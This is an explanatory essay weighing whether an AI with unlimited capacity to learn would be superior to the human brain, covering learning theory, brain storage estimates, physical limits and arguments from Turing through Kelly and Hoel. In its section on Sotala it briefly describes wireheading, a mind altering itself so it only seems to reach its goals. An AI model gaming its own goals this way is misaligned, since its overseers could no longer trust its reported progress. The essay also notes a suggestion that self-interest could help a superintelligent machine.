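# Would an Artificial Mind with Unlimited Capacity to Learn Be Superior to the Human Brain?

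## The question and what its words mean

An artificial mind is a machine that learns, reasons or acts in ways that people associate with brains. The idea of making one by teaching it is about as old as computing. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that programmers write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes the next half-century of attempts, in which programs learned for a while and then stalled at a low level. The AI systems in wide use today are artificial neural networks, which get nearly all their abilities from training on data.

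Some people conclude that a machine that could learn without limit would be superior to a human brain for that reason alone. Others argue that the strengths of any design of mind bring weaknesses, so artificial and human minds are about equal overall, each better in different domains. A domain is a kind of task on which one can compare minds, such as mathematics, movement or dealing with people.

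### The two arguments

The superiority argument runs as follows.

1. An artificial mind could have an unlimited capacity to learn.
2. The human brain has only a limited capacity to learn.
3. A mind with an unlimited capacity to learn could come to match a limited mind in every domain and surpass it in some.
4. A mind that could do this is superior to the other, whatever either of them has learned so far.

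The argument's conclusion is that an artificial mind with an unlimited capacity to learn would be superior to the human brain. Someone can grant premise 1 for the sake of argument and still reject that conclusion.

The trade-off argument starts from scarcity.

5. Every mind has a finite resource budget: so much memory, energy, time, data and computation to spend.
6. On a finite budget, a mind gains ability in some domains only by giving up ability in others.
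7. Across all domains, the gains and losses come to roughly the same total for every mind.

Therefore artificial and human minds are roughly equal overall.

The argument depends mostly on premise 7. Even if every gain brings a loss, the total gains and losses need not be equal. Premise 6 also needs a qualification, because it holds only on the frontier, the set of designs that cannot do better at one thing without doing worse at another, given the same resources. A badly designed mind can improve at everything at once, and so can a mind that gets more resources.

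Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept something close to premises 5 and 6. They argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at those. Yet they hope for a machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which is far from rough equality. So one can believe in trade-offs and still reject premise 7.

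### "Inherently" and "merely"

People often state the superiority argument more strongly, saying that an artificial mind would be *inherently* superior *merely* because it can learn without limit. The two adverbs make the claim depend only on capacity to learn, which is what a mind could come to know or do given experience. An untrained neural network has random numbers for its internal settings and cannot add two and two. If its capacity were unlimited, premise 4 would already rank it above a working mathematician. A defender can accept this and reply that "superior" means superior in potential, but that is a weaker claim than most people will take the word to make.

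Researchers who try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability) also disagree about whether a system must be able to learn tasks or already be able to do them. The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises learning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that benchmark scores measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general capacity to reason.

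Chollet, though, measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, and a mind with unlimited capacity could still be very inefficient. Premise 1 could be true of a mind that needed ten thousand years to learn to tie a knot. Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports, fits the superiority argument even less well. Under that definition, a mind with no limits would not rank highest, because it would never need to adapt with limited resources.

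### How a brain and a network store what they learn

Nerve cells, or neurons, pass signals across junctions called synapses. Experience can strengthen a synapse, a change called long-term potentiation, and the receiving neuron may grow new spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit. The opposite change, long-term depression, weakens a synapse. On the standard account, what a brain has learned lies in the resulting pattern of synapse strengths.

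In *Neural ensembles*, Hansel and Yuste (2024) regard a 2014 experiment as the ultimate proof that these changes cause memory. The experimenters paired a foot shock with light pulses that activated nerve fibres leading to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and the animals learned to fear the stimulation. The fear memory switched off when the experimenters weakened the fibres' synapses and came back when they strengthened them again.

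Learning removes connections in the brain as well as adding them. In *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning*, researchers followed thousands of boutons, the swellings on a nerve fibre that pass on its signals, while mice learned a new movement. New boutons were more likely to respond to rewarded movements, and learning stabilised them, while boutons that responded to unrewarded movements tended to disappear.

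Memory may not depend on synapses alone. Hansel and Yuste argue that a neuron's excitability, its readiness to fire, is a second mechanism. The evidence is mixed. In rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal, the extra excitability of certain neurons began to fade after three days, while the learned blink lasted through all 180 days of recording. Hansel and Yuste suggest that the brain could switch excitability back on when it needs the memory. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, still call the engram, the physical trace of a memory, a hypothetical construct, and they discuss several competing models of it. Any estimate of the brain's storage capacity therefore relies on an unsettled account of what stores memories.

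An artificial neural network is a large collection of arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After the program has repeated this an enormous number of times, the weights hold what the network has learned.

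Developers commonly freeze a system's weights before releasing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on learning systems in deployment, calls this practice "train-then-fix". *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) explains that a language model with frozen weights can still adapt to examples in its input. Developers can also give it a store of notes outside the network. Continual learning requires more than this, because the system must learn new things over a long life without losing old knowledge or the ability to learn more. Brains do this imperfectly, but they do change as they work.

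### What "unlimited" can mean

In a public quarrel with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis wrote that a general system is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory ...", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His sentence combines three separate ideas of unlimited learning, which concern memory, time and the range of what a mind can learn. A mind could be unlimited in one of these and not in the others.

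Unlimited memory is the easiest kind of unlimited capacity to imagine. *Plenty of room above us* contrasts the brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on what the body can supply, with machines, to which engineers can keep adding hardware. But an archive could hold a record of every chess game ever played and still be unable to choose a move. And a machine whose memory can always be expanded still has a finite amount at any given time.

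Unlimited time means that learning never stops. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts a program that masters the board game Go, and can then stop learning, with agents that learn forever. Learning forever does not guarantee a growing stock of knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper who relearns the summer prices every June and forgets them every October never stops learning. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) points out that an agent can meet the definition of continual reinforcement learning by switching forever among a finite set of policies (rules for choosing actions) without producing anything new.

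A mind with unlimited range could learn anything. Hassabis meant this kind of capacity, since he appealed to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape for memory. (Even a Turing machine is limited to what is "computable", which excludes problems that no program can solve.) Hall distinguishes range from speed and volume, because a slower computer can eventually do anything that a faster one of the same kind can. He observes that nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, yet people find ways to represent such objects and predict their properties. He writes that we feel like "slow Turing machines with short tapes".

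This is a problem for the superiority argument. Hassabis said that human brains, too, are approximate Turing machines. If he is right, premise 2 is false as a claim about range, and the machine's only advantages are memory and time. Goldfeder and colleagues think he is wrong to set practical limits aside, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. If they are right, the same objection applies to any machine that anyone could build, although its fraction might be much larger, and premise 1 becomes doubtful. Premise 1 is plausible for memory, but premise 3 needs unlimited range, so it is an easy mistake to defend premise 1 for memory alone and then rely on premise 3.

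More storage and more time also don't determine how a learner gets from examples to a rule. Suppose it sees the numbers 1, 2, 4. The next is 8 if each number doubles, and 7 if the gap grows by one each time. Both rules fit the data, so the learner needs assumptions that lead it to prefer one of them. These assumptions are its inductive bias. Hall sets out an argument against unlimited learners, which is that every learning system needs an inductive bias, and that a stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows its range. He does not find this decisive, mainly because he sees no upper bound on what the scientific community as a whole can learn in the long run.

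### What "superior" can mean

In its most modest sense, "superior" means better in a given domain. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with the best computers. Such a result establishes superiority only in chess.

"More capable overall" is much harder to define. Overall capability is a single score, so someone has to choose the domains, weight them and decide how to combine the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) took ten cognitive domains from the psychology of human intelligence and gave each a tenth of the total. On this scale, where 100% stands for a well-educated adult, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The paper deliberately left out physical skills, and including them would have changed the totals.

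Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the domain scores and changed only the averaging. GPT-5 gets 58% with the ordinary arithmetic mean (he works from a total one point higher), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The results differ so much because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and only an arithmetic mean lets strengths elsewhere make up for a zero. The geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaces the zero score with a tiny positive number. Both models are old by now, but the arithmetic would work the same way on their successors.

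*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that comparisons with "human-level" intelligence have no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one measure and no fixed resource budget. Premise 7 depends on such a combined measure. Premise 4 does too, if "superior" means more capable overall and the machine has so far surpassed the brain in only some domains.

"Superior" can also mean "of greater worth." Calling a mind superior in this sense is an ethical claim, related to the idea of moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Few people think a chess program has greater worth than the person it beats.

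### General and capable

A mind is general if it succeeds across many kinds of task, and capable if it succeeds at hard ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, gave each property its own measure. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and plot the share of tasks that a mind gets right at each difficulty, ψ(h). Capability is the area under that curve:

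Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a single step, with success at everything up to some difficulty and failure beyond it. To measure the departure from a step they compute the spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One mind solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and its spread is 0, so its generality is infinite. Another mind solves half the tasks at every difficulty, so it can do some very hard things but fails at half of the trivial ones. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is only 0.2.

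The same researchers compared 48 people and 12 artificial systems on letter series, where the task is to find the missing or next letter in a sequence. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions reached high capability scores but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed that pattern and failed easy ones that followed another, which is a sign of a strong inductive bias. The reverse case would be an assistant that could do a very wide range of tasks, but only simple ones.

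The more capable minds were mostly not the narrower ones, although premise 6 seems to suggest they would be. Across tests that ranged from mazes for people to physical puzzles for orangutans, the correlation between capability and generality was usually close to zero or positive, and it was clearly negative in only one case, among programs that classify flowers. These results are weaker evidence against premise 6 than they look, because premise 6 is about what a mind must give up when its resource budget stays the same, and these comparisons do not hold the budget constant.

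## The case that unlimited learning would make an artificial mind superior

Proponents of the superiority argument rarely claimed that a machine could learn without limit. They mostly argued that engineers can keep enlarging, speeding up and redesigning a machine long after a brain has reached its limits. This claim is more modest than premise 1 and easier to defend.

### Machines that learn and machines that design

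Turing (1950) proposed building a child machine and teaching it, partly because programming looked so slow. He thought a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ bits (binary digits) of storage to pass for a person in a written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that programmers could write the mechanism and let education fill the sheets.

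Turing assumed that the machine's education would take about as much work as a child's, so his machine learns no better than a person. Its advantage is that the experimenter can change the learner as well as the lessons. If one child machine learns badly, the experimenter can look for the cause and build another, which should be quicker than evolution by random mutation. Turing also noticed that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments receives roughly no more information than the number of them. Extra memory would not remove this limit, so the teacher also needs a richer channel, such as language.

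In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess how later ones would work.

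In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out this reasoning as explicit premises. His premises are that people will build a machine as intelligent as an average human, then one more intelligent than any human, and that this machine will lead to others that exceed the cleverest human by as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse. The step past the human level depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making minds that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, because getting better at reproduction does not produce cleverer children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

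The last step also assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers how this could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every generation would improve on the last, but the total gain would approach only about 21%. He replies that small differences in ability seem to have large effects, and contrasts Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing comparable. That contrast is a reason to expect large returns near the human level, but it is little evidence about much later generations of machines.

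Chalmers also addresses the difficulty of measuring overall capability. His argument doesn't require a general measure of intelligence, only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. He considers it an open question how many abilities would do so. Skill at calculation may rise with intelligence more reliably than wisdom does. This is a serious gap in the superiority argument, because premise 3 is that the machine could match a human in *every* domain, and abilities in some domains could lag behind runaway progress in programming.

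It is also unclear whose capacity is growing in Good's story. The first machine may learn very little, since the improvement comes from its successors. If their abilities count towards the capacity of the machine that designed them, then the first machine's abilities should count towards the capacity of the people who designed it. The superiority argument would be stronger if it compared people directly with the later machines.

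The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the potential of computers "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks", whereas people are strong mainly at tasks that long mattered for survival. He imagined human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. He compared rising computer performance to a flood that he expected to cover the peaks within about half a century.

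The flood is a helpful picture of premise 3, but the universality behind it means only that a computer can run a program for any computable task once somebody has the program. Learning is one way to find the program, but universality doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. Moravec adds that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task. He thinks the extra resources are often justified, because engineers can reprogram the general machine when the task changes but have to replace the specialized one.

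### Four groups of advantages

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives the fullest list of reasons to expect a digital mind to outperform a person. Sotala uses "digital mind" to mean any mind that runs on a computer, including a hypothetical copy of a human mind as well as an AI designed from scratch. He sorts the reasons into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and human handicaps.

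Hardware helps a learner because it can get through more material. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. But chip makers have increasingly added processors that work side by side instead of making each one faster, and side-by-side work has a limit known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, the speedup is

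1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 20 times faster, and a million processors hardly improve on that. Sotala answers that extra processors still let a mind take on larger problems and consider more things at once, much like a bigger working memory. Neither faster processors nor more of them shorten a wait for the outside world, so a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a forester still has to wait for the trees to grow.

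Self-improvement lets a mind get more out of the same experience and hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from better hardware and roughly 43,000 from better algorithms. Human programmers made the algorithmic improvements, so they are evidence that software can improve enormously, but not that a machine would find such improvements by itself.

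A digital mind might also design new mental modules, which are parts specialised for one kind of information. Sotala gives the example of a module for perceiving the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives colour. He argues that specialised modules outperform general-purpose ones because a system without the right predispositions has too many possible solutions to search. These predispositions are the inductive biases discussed earlier, and the ability to design new ones partly answers the objection that every bias narrows a learner's range. A brain inherits many of its biases, while a machine that could rewrite itself might adopt a new bias for each new subject. It would still have to learn which bias suits each subject.

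Such a mind could also do without boredom and fatigue. Sotala sees a danger here, called wireheading, where a mind may alter itself so that it only seems to be reaching its goals. A student who could remove the unpleasantness of a wrong answer would have less reason to look for the right one.

The human handicaps are biases in reasoning that make people learn the wrong things from evidence. People asked how much a company will grow tend to answer an easier question, such as how fast it has grown so far. They may also adopt beliefs because those beliefs win allies. Sotala suggests that an AI might never have such biases, but he wrote before developers began training AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, from which a system can pick up human biases. Some of the biases are also sensible shortcuts for a mind with little computing power, so a machine may need extra computation to do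 without them.

Sotala cautions that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying require minds that are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improvement could be slow. According to a commentary on his paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the case is reasonably powerful but incomplete, because a list of advantages does not show that they are the kind that would set off an intelligence explosion. But the argument for superiority does not require an explosion, since a slow accumulation of the same advantages would be enough.

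### What one copy learns

Sotala classes copying as a cooperative advantage, and it is probably the strongest of all the advantages for learning. Moravec noted that animals learn individually, but people can copy what one robot has learned to another. The speech programs of the 1990s took months or years to train, but every customer's copy came fully trained. He expected factories to train robots using computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own.

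After nine months of pregnancy, a human child needs another two or three decades to become productive in many kinds of work. Sotala puts the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, using figures from 2010. The only cost of copying a digital mind is access to the hardware to run it on. If a skill takes 5,000 hours to learn, a thousand people need five million hours in total to learn it, and the next generation has to learn it again. A machine that has spent 5,000 hours learning the skill can be copied a thousand times with the skill intact.

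People pass on what they know through speech, books and schools, but someone who reads a book on the violin still has to practise. A copy of an artificial mind would already have the skills that the original gained through practice.

It is harder to combine what different copies have learned. If a thousand copies each spent 5,000 hours on a different skill and then pooled the results, every copy would have a thousand skills. This would be a huge advantage over people, and Sotala describes something similar, on the condition that skills come in self-contained modules. In an ordinary neural network they often do not, because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and two copies that learn different things change those weights in different ways. Engineers can train one system on all the copies' experiences, but this repeats much of the learning.

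Copies also share the original's mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is no evidence that they are right. They also may not work together as smoothly as Sotala hopes. He thinks that designers could build minds with no self-interest, but IEET's commentary raises the possibility that some self-interest would be useful to any superintelligent machine.

### How much a person can learn

Premise 2 is that the brain's capacity to learn is limited. This is surely true of the volume it can learn, though the limit may not be the one people expect, that the brain fills up.

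Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower ones. Moravec's estimate was near the top of that range. He assumed a hundred trillion synapses storing one byte (eight bits) each, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, replaced the one-byte assumption with a measurement. They reconstructed a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same nerve fibre to the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecise the storage is. The differences were small enough to allow at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) per synapse. With Moravec's number of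 synapses, this comes to 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or nearly 60 terabytes. The figure is rough because it applies a measurement from one region of a rat's brain to the whole human brain and assumes that synapses store memories.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated how much people retain, using the rates at which they take in and lose information in memory experiments. His answer was around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. The estimate from synapses is several hundred thousand times as large. The gap does not show that the brain is nearly empty, because synapses must also hold everything that lets a person see, walk and speak. Still, running out of room does not seem to be why adults stop learning.

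The rate of intake is a more likely bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about a billion. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the earlier letters make it easy to guess. If people also learn at about 10 bits a second, they would take in 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or roughly two gigabytes, over 80 years with 16 waking hours a day. A cable that carries a billion bits a second could deliver that in 17 seconds. The assumed learning rate may be too low for an infant learning to see, who presumably uses far more of what the eyes supply, but it seems closer to the truth for facts and deliberate study.

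Lifespan also limits how much a person can learn. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) proposes identifying what people cannot learn by estimating how fast an average person would progress at a task and checking whether 120 years would be enough. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about five billion words in 120 years. No single person, however clever, could learn a subject that required more reading than that, but a fast enough computer might finish the reading in an afternoon.

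These numbers support the superiority argument where volume is what matters, although a machine that learned inefficiently would lose much of the advantage.

### Physical ceilings

Premise 1 is false if "unlimited" is meant literally, because every machine is made of finite matter, runs on finite energy and has to move signals across space.

The energy limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer (no relation to the memory estimate), who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is

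E = kT ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This bears directly on endless learning. A mind with a finite memory must eventually overwrite old contents to store new ones, and each overwritten bit costs energy. It could avoid the cost by never erasing anything, but then it would need more and more memory.

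The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is extremely small, however. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10¹⁴ instructions a second to match the brain. Even if each instruction erased a thousand bits, a machine working at the minimum could run about 70,000 times that many instructions on the same power.

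Signal speed also constrains the brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres a second, two million times as fast. A nerve signal at top speed would take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine 300 kilometres wide could have no more internal signal delay than a brain.

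Beyond that size, the delays start to matter. At a fixed density, a thousand times as much memory takes up a thousand times the volume, so the machine is ten times as wide and signals take ten times as long to cross it. A signal through fibre to the far side of the Earth takes about a tenth of a second, nearly 70 times as long as a signal takes to cross a brain. A mind spread over that distance would have to think slowly as a whole, or let its parts think separately and exchange results now and then. At some point it would be more natural to call it a community. A mind that keeps adding memory therefore gives up some speed or some unity, but only at a scale that no brain could approach.

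Defenders of the superiority argument accept that there are limits. Chalmers discusses a "speed explosion" in which AI designers double the speed of their own hardware every two years of their working time. Each doubling also speeds up the designers, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. He says the laws of physics rule this out, but he argues that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach them.

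Sotala supports the same reply with numbers. He cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could carry out at most 10⁴⁰ operations a second if made of ordinary matter, or 10⁵⁰ if made of exotic matter that explodes during the calculation. The lower limit is still 10¹⁵ times the highest figure Sotala gives for simulating a human brain in full detail, which is 10²⁵ operations a second. Lloyd's figures are upper bounds that don't show how to build such a computer, and operations per second don't measure intelligence. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that a brain is close to the best that is physically possible.

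So a defender can replace "unlimited" with "vastly greater", but premise 3 still depends on the range of what the mind can learn as well as the amount. Yampolskiy points out that humans lack some abilities that other animals have, and a larger mind could likewise lack something that a smaller one has.

### If people can already understand everything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that no machine could understand something that people are inherently unable to understand, because people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If a machine understood something that baffled us only because we lacked speed or memory, we could make up the difference with paper, computers and patience. Any other obstacle would mean that part of the world is beyond human explanation in principle, and Deutsch thinks that believing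 this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Yampolskiy answers that some tasks are beyond any unaided human. AI systems can estimate a person's face from a voice recording, and predict age, gender and whether someone smokes from a photograph of the retina. He quotes Chollet's observation that people do much worse at a route-planning puzzle when the goal changes from the shortest route to the longest, worse even than a very simple rule. He also quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked why it should surprise us if there are thoughts we cannot think, when dogs can smell odours we cannot.

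These examples do not refute Deutsch, because Yampolskiy is writing about what people can learn efficiently and without computers. A person with enough paper could do the retina program's arithmetic by hand and get the same prediction without understanding why it is right. So for Deutsch to be right, it is not enough that people can follow any program. Whenever there is something to understand, there must also be an explanation that a person can understand.

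Some explanations may be too long for a person to learn. If the shortest adequate account of some pattern ran to 10¹² bits, a person who learned 10 bits a second would need thousands of years to absorb it. Deutsch would class this as a shortage of time and memory rather than a limit on what people can understand in principle, but someone who lives 80 years could not learn the explanation either way.

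A difference in speed can also be very large. Moravec estimates that a person doing general-purpose calculation carries out less than one instruction a second, while the computer he thought would match a brain carries out 10¹⁴. A person would need over three million years to work through one second of that computer's activity, and about 11 billion years to work through an hour. This is the worst case for people, since nobody thinks by imitating a computer, and Moravec estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second at the tasks it is built for. But when a problem does not suit those built-in abilities, solving it may be possible for people in principle yet take longer than the universe will last.

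Deutsch can reply that people have computers and so do not work by hand. That is a good defence of what humanity can achieve, but it replaces the human brain in the comparison with a brain aided by a machine. The machine's speed and memory are no evidence that the brain itself equals an artificial mind. If the machine may itself be an artificial mind, everything it could ever understand counts as within human reach, and the objection is true by definition.

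The claim that humans could understand anything a machine could is stronger when it is about many people working together. Mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, in a proof that runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. A civilisation can divide up an explanation that is too long for any one person. Sotala notes, however, that human organisations lose efficiency as they grow. Yampolskiy thinks that a single AI with all the abilities of existing systems would outperform any individual, but he is not sure that it would outperform humanity as a whole. Greater speed and memory could therefore let a machine understand things that a single brain never would, but it is much harder to name anything that a machine could understand and humanity, with its libraries and computers, could not.

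## The case that trade-offs leave minds roughly equal

Most people who argue from trade-offs stop short of premise 7. They conclude that no mind can be best at everything, or that human intelligence is one kind among many. Either conclusion could be true even if minds were very unequal.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), now on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues against seeing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the lower rungs, geniuses higher up and machines about to pass them. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking of animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, although its mind is weaker in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many types of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter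 than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

Kelly takes an alternative picture from biology. If one draws the tree of life as a disc, with the earliest life at the centre and today's species around the rim, humans sit on the same ring as cockroaches and bacteria. He calls them all equally evolved because each has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. This is the closest he comes to saying that minds are equal, but the two claims are not very close. A long ancestry shows that a species is good at surviving, but it doesn't show that the species is as good as people at other tasks, such as playing chess or building bridges.

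Kelly's other main argument, drawn from engineering, is that a designer cannot maximise every ability at once: "You can only have tradeoffs." A Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably but none very well, and he thinks a mind that tries to do everything will likewise lose to specialised minds at their own specialities. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. After two hundred years, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects hundreds of unfamiliar kinds of artificial mind that exceed people in many respects, but none that exceeds them in every respect. He therefore rejects premise 3, but this does not commit him to premise 7, since a machine could fall short of people in one domain and be far ahead in all the others.

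One of his examples counts against premise 7. He lists 26 possible minds, many of which people might call superhuman. The first, which he calls the easiest to imagine, is a mind like a human one that answers faster. It would do everything a person does, but sooner, and it need not be worse at anything. If such a mind is possible, then two minds can be unequal overall, and we can see this without weighing one ability against another.

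Kelly could reply that such a mind would cost too much to build. He argues that two computers made of very different materials may eventually run the same program, but not at the same speed, so only something like brain tissue could think much as humans do in real time. But a machine can do a task well without doing it the way people do. Kelly points out that engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has.

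He also suggests that people may already be close to the limit of intelligence. He argues that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence is probably finite too, and asks why the limit could not be us. The question is fair, but he offers no evidence that we are at or near the limit. He ends by admitting that he could be wrong about all of this and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

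Kelly's best argument for anything like equality is that progress needs more than intelligence, which is a separate point from trade-offs. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism". To find out how cells age, a researcher has to wait for cells to age, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. If two minds must wait ten years for the same experiment, the cleverer one may finish only slightly sooner. A cleverer mind might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, so it would still have an advantage, but in some domains that advantage could be much smaller than the difference in intelligence suggests.

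### The impossible organism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up Kelly's argument in a July 2017 essay, since updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says we can define such an organism but not build it, because a mutation that suits one environment will often, perhaps always, make the organism less fit in others. He thinks the same is true of minds, and that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, instantly find two matching pixels in the noise on a television screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and also factor enormous numbers.

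He calls the general rule a "No Free Lunch principle", after the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learners have the same average performance when every possible problem is weighted equally. Hoel does not want to rely directly on the theorems, because they don't account for how likely each problem is to come up, so he supports his principle with analogies and examples. In one example, Julian Togelius, who studies AI through computer games, compared programs and found that none played well across the whole selection of games. In a later note at the end of the essay, Hoel acknowledges that single systems now do very well at multiple tasks, which weakens this evidence.

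The superorganism also has to beat the best specialist in every environment, a much higher standard than beating the human brain, which is all the superiority argument requires. In a comment on Hoel's essay, a reader observes that the theorems don't stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader agrees that there may be a boundary beyond which every gain requires a loss, but says that humans could be a long way from it. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast a machine can move, but a machine can be far below that limit and still be very fast by human standards.

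To answer this, Hoel would need to show that the human brain is already close to the frontier, and that more resources would not move the frontier very far. He doesn't try to show either in detail.

In the same later note, Hoel says he now expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks there can be no superintelligence, by which he means a mind that would see people as children at best and ants at worst. These views are in some tension. An AI with the full breadth of human ability would presumably keep a computer's speed at arithmetic, unless it somehow lost that speed in gaining the breadth. It would then match people in most domains and beat them in at least one. Hoel can accept that such an AI would be slightly ahead of people, because it would be nothing like the superintelligence he rules out.

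### Specialised humans

Yann LeCun argues from the limits of human intelligence. His quarrel with Hassabis began when LeCun called the concept of general intelligence nonsense on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. For example, he said, they play chess badly because they lack the memory to explore enough branches of possible moves.

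According to The Decoder, Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the kinds of problem it learns from, so he accepts something like premise 6. But he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He found it more telling that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

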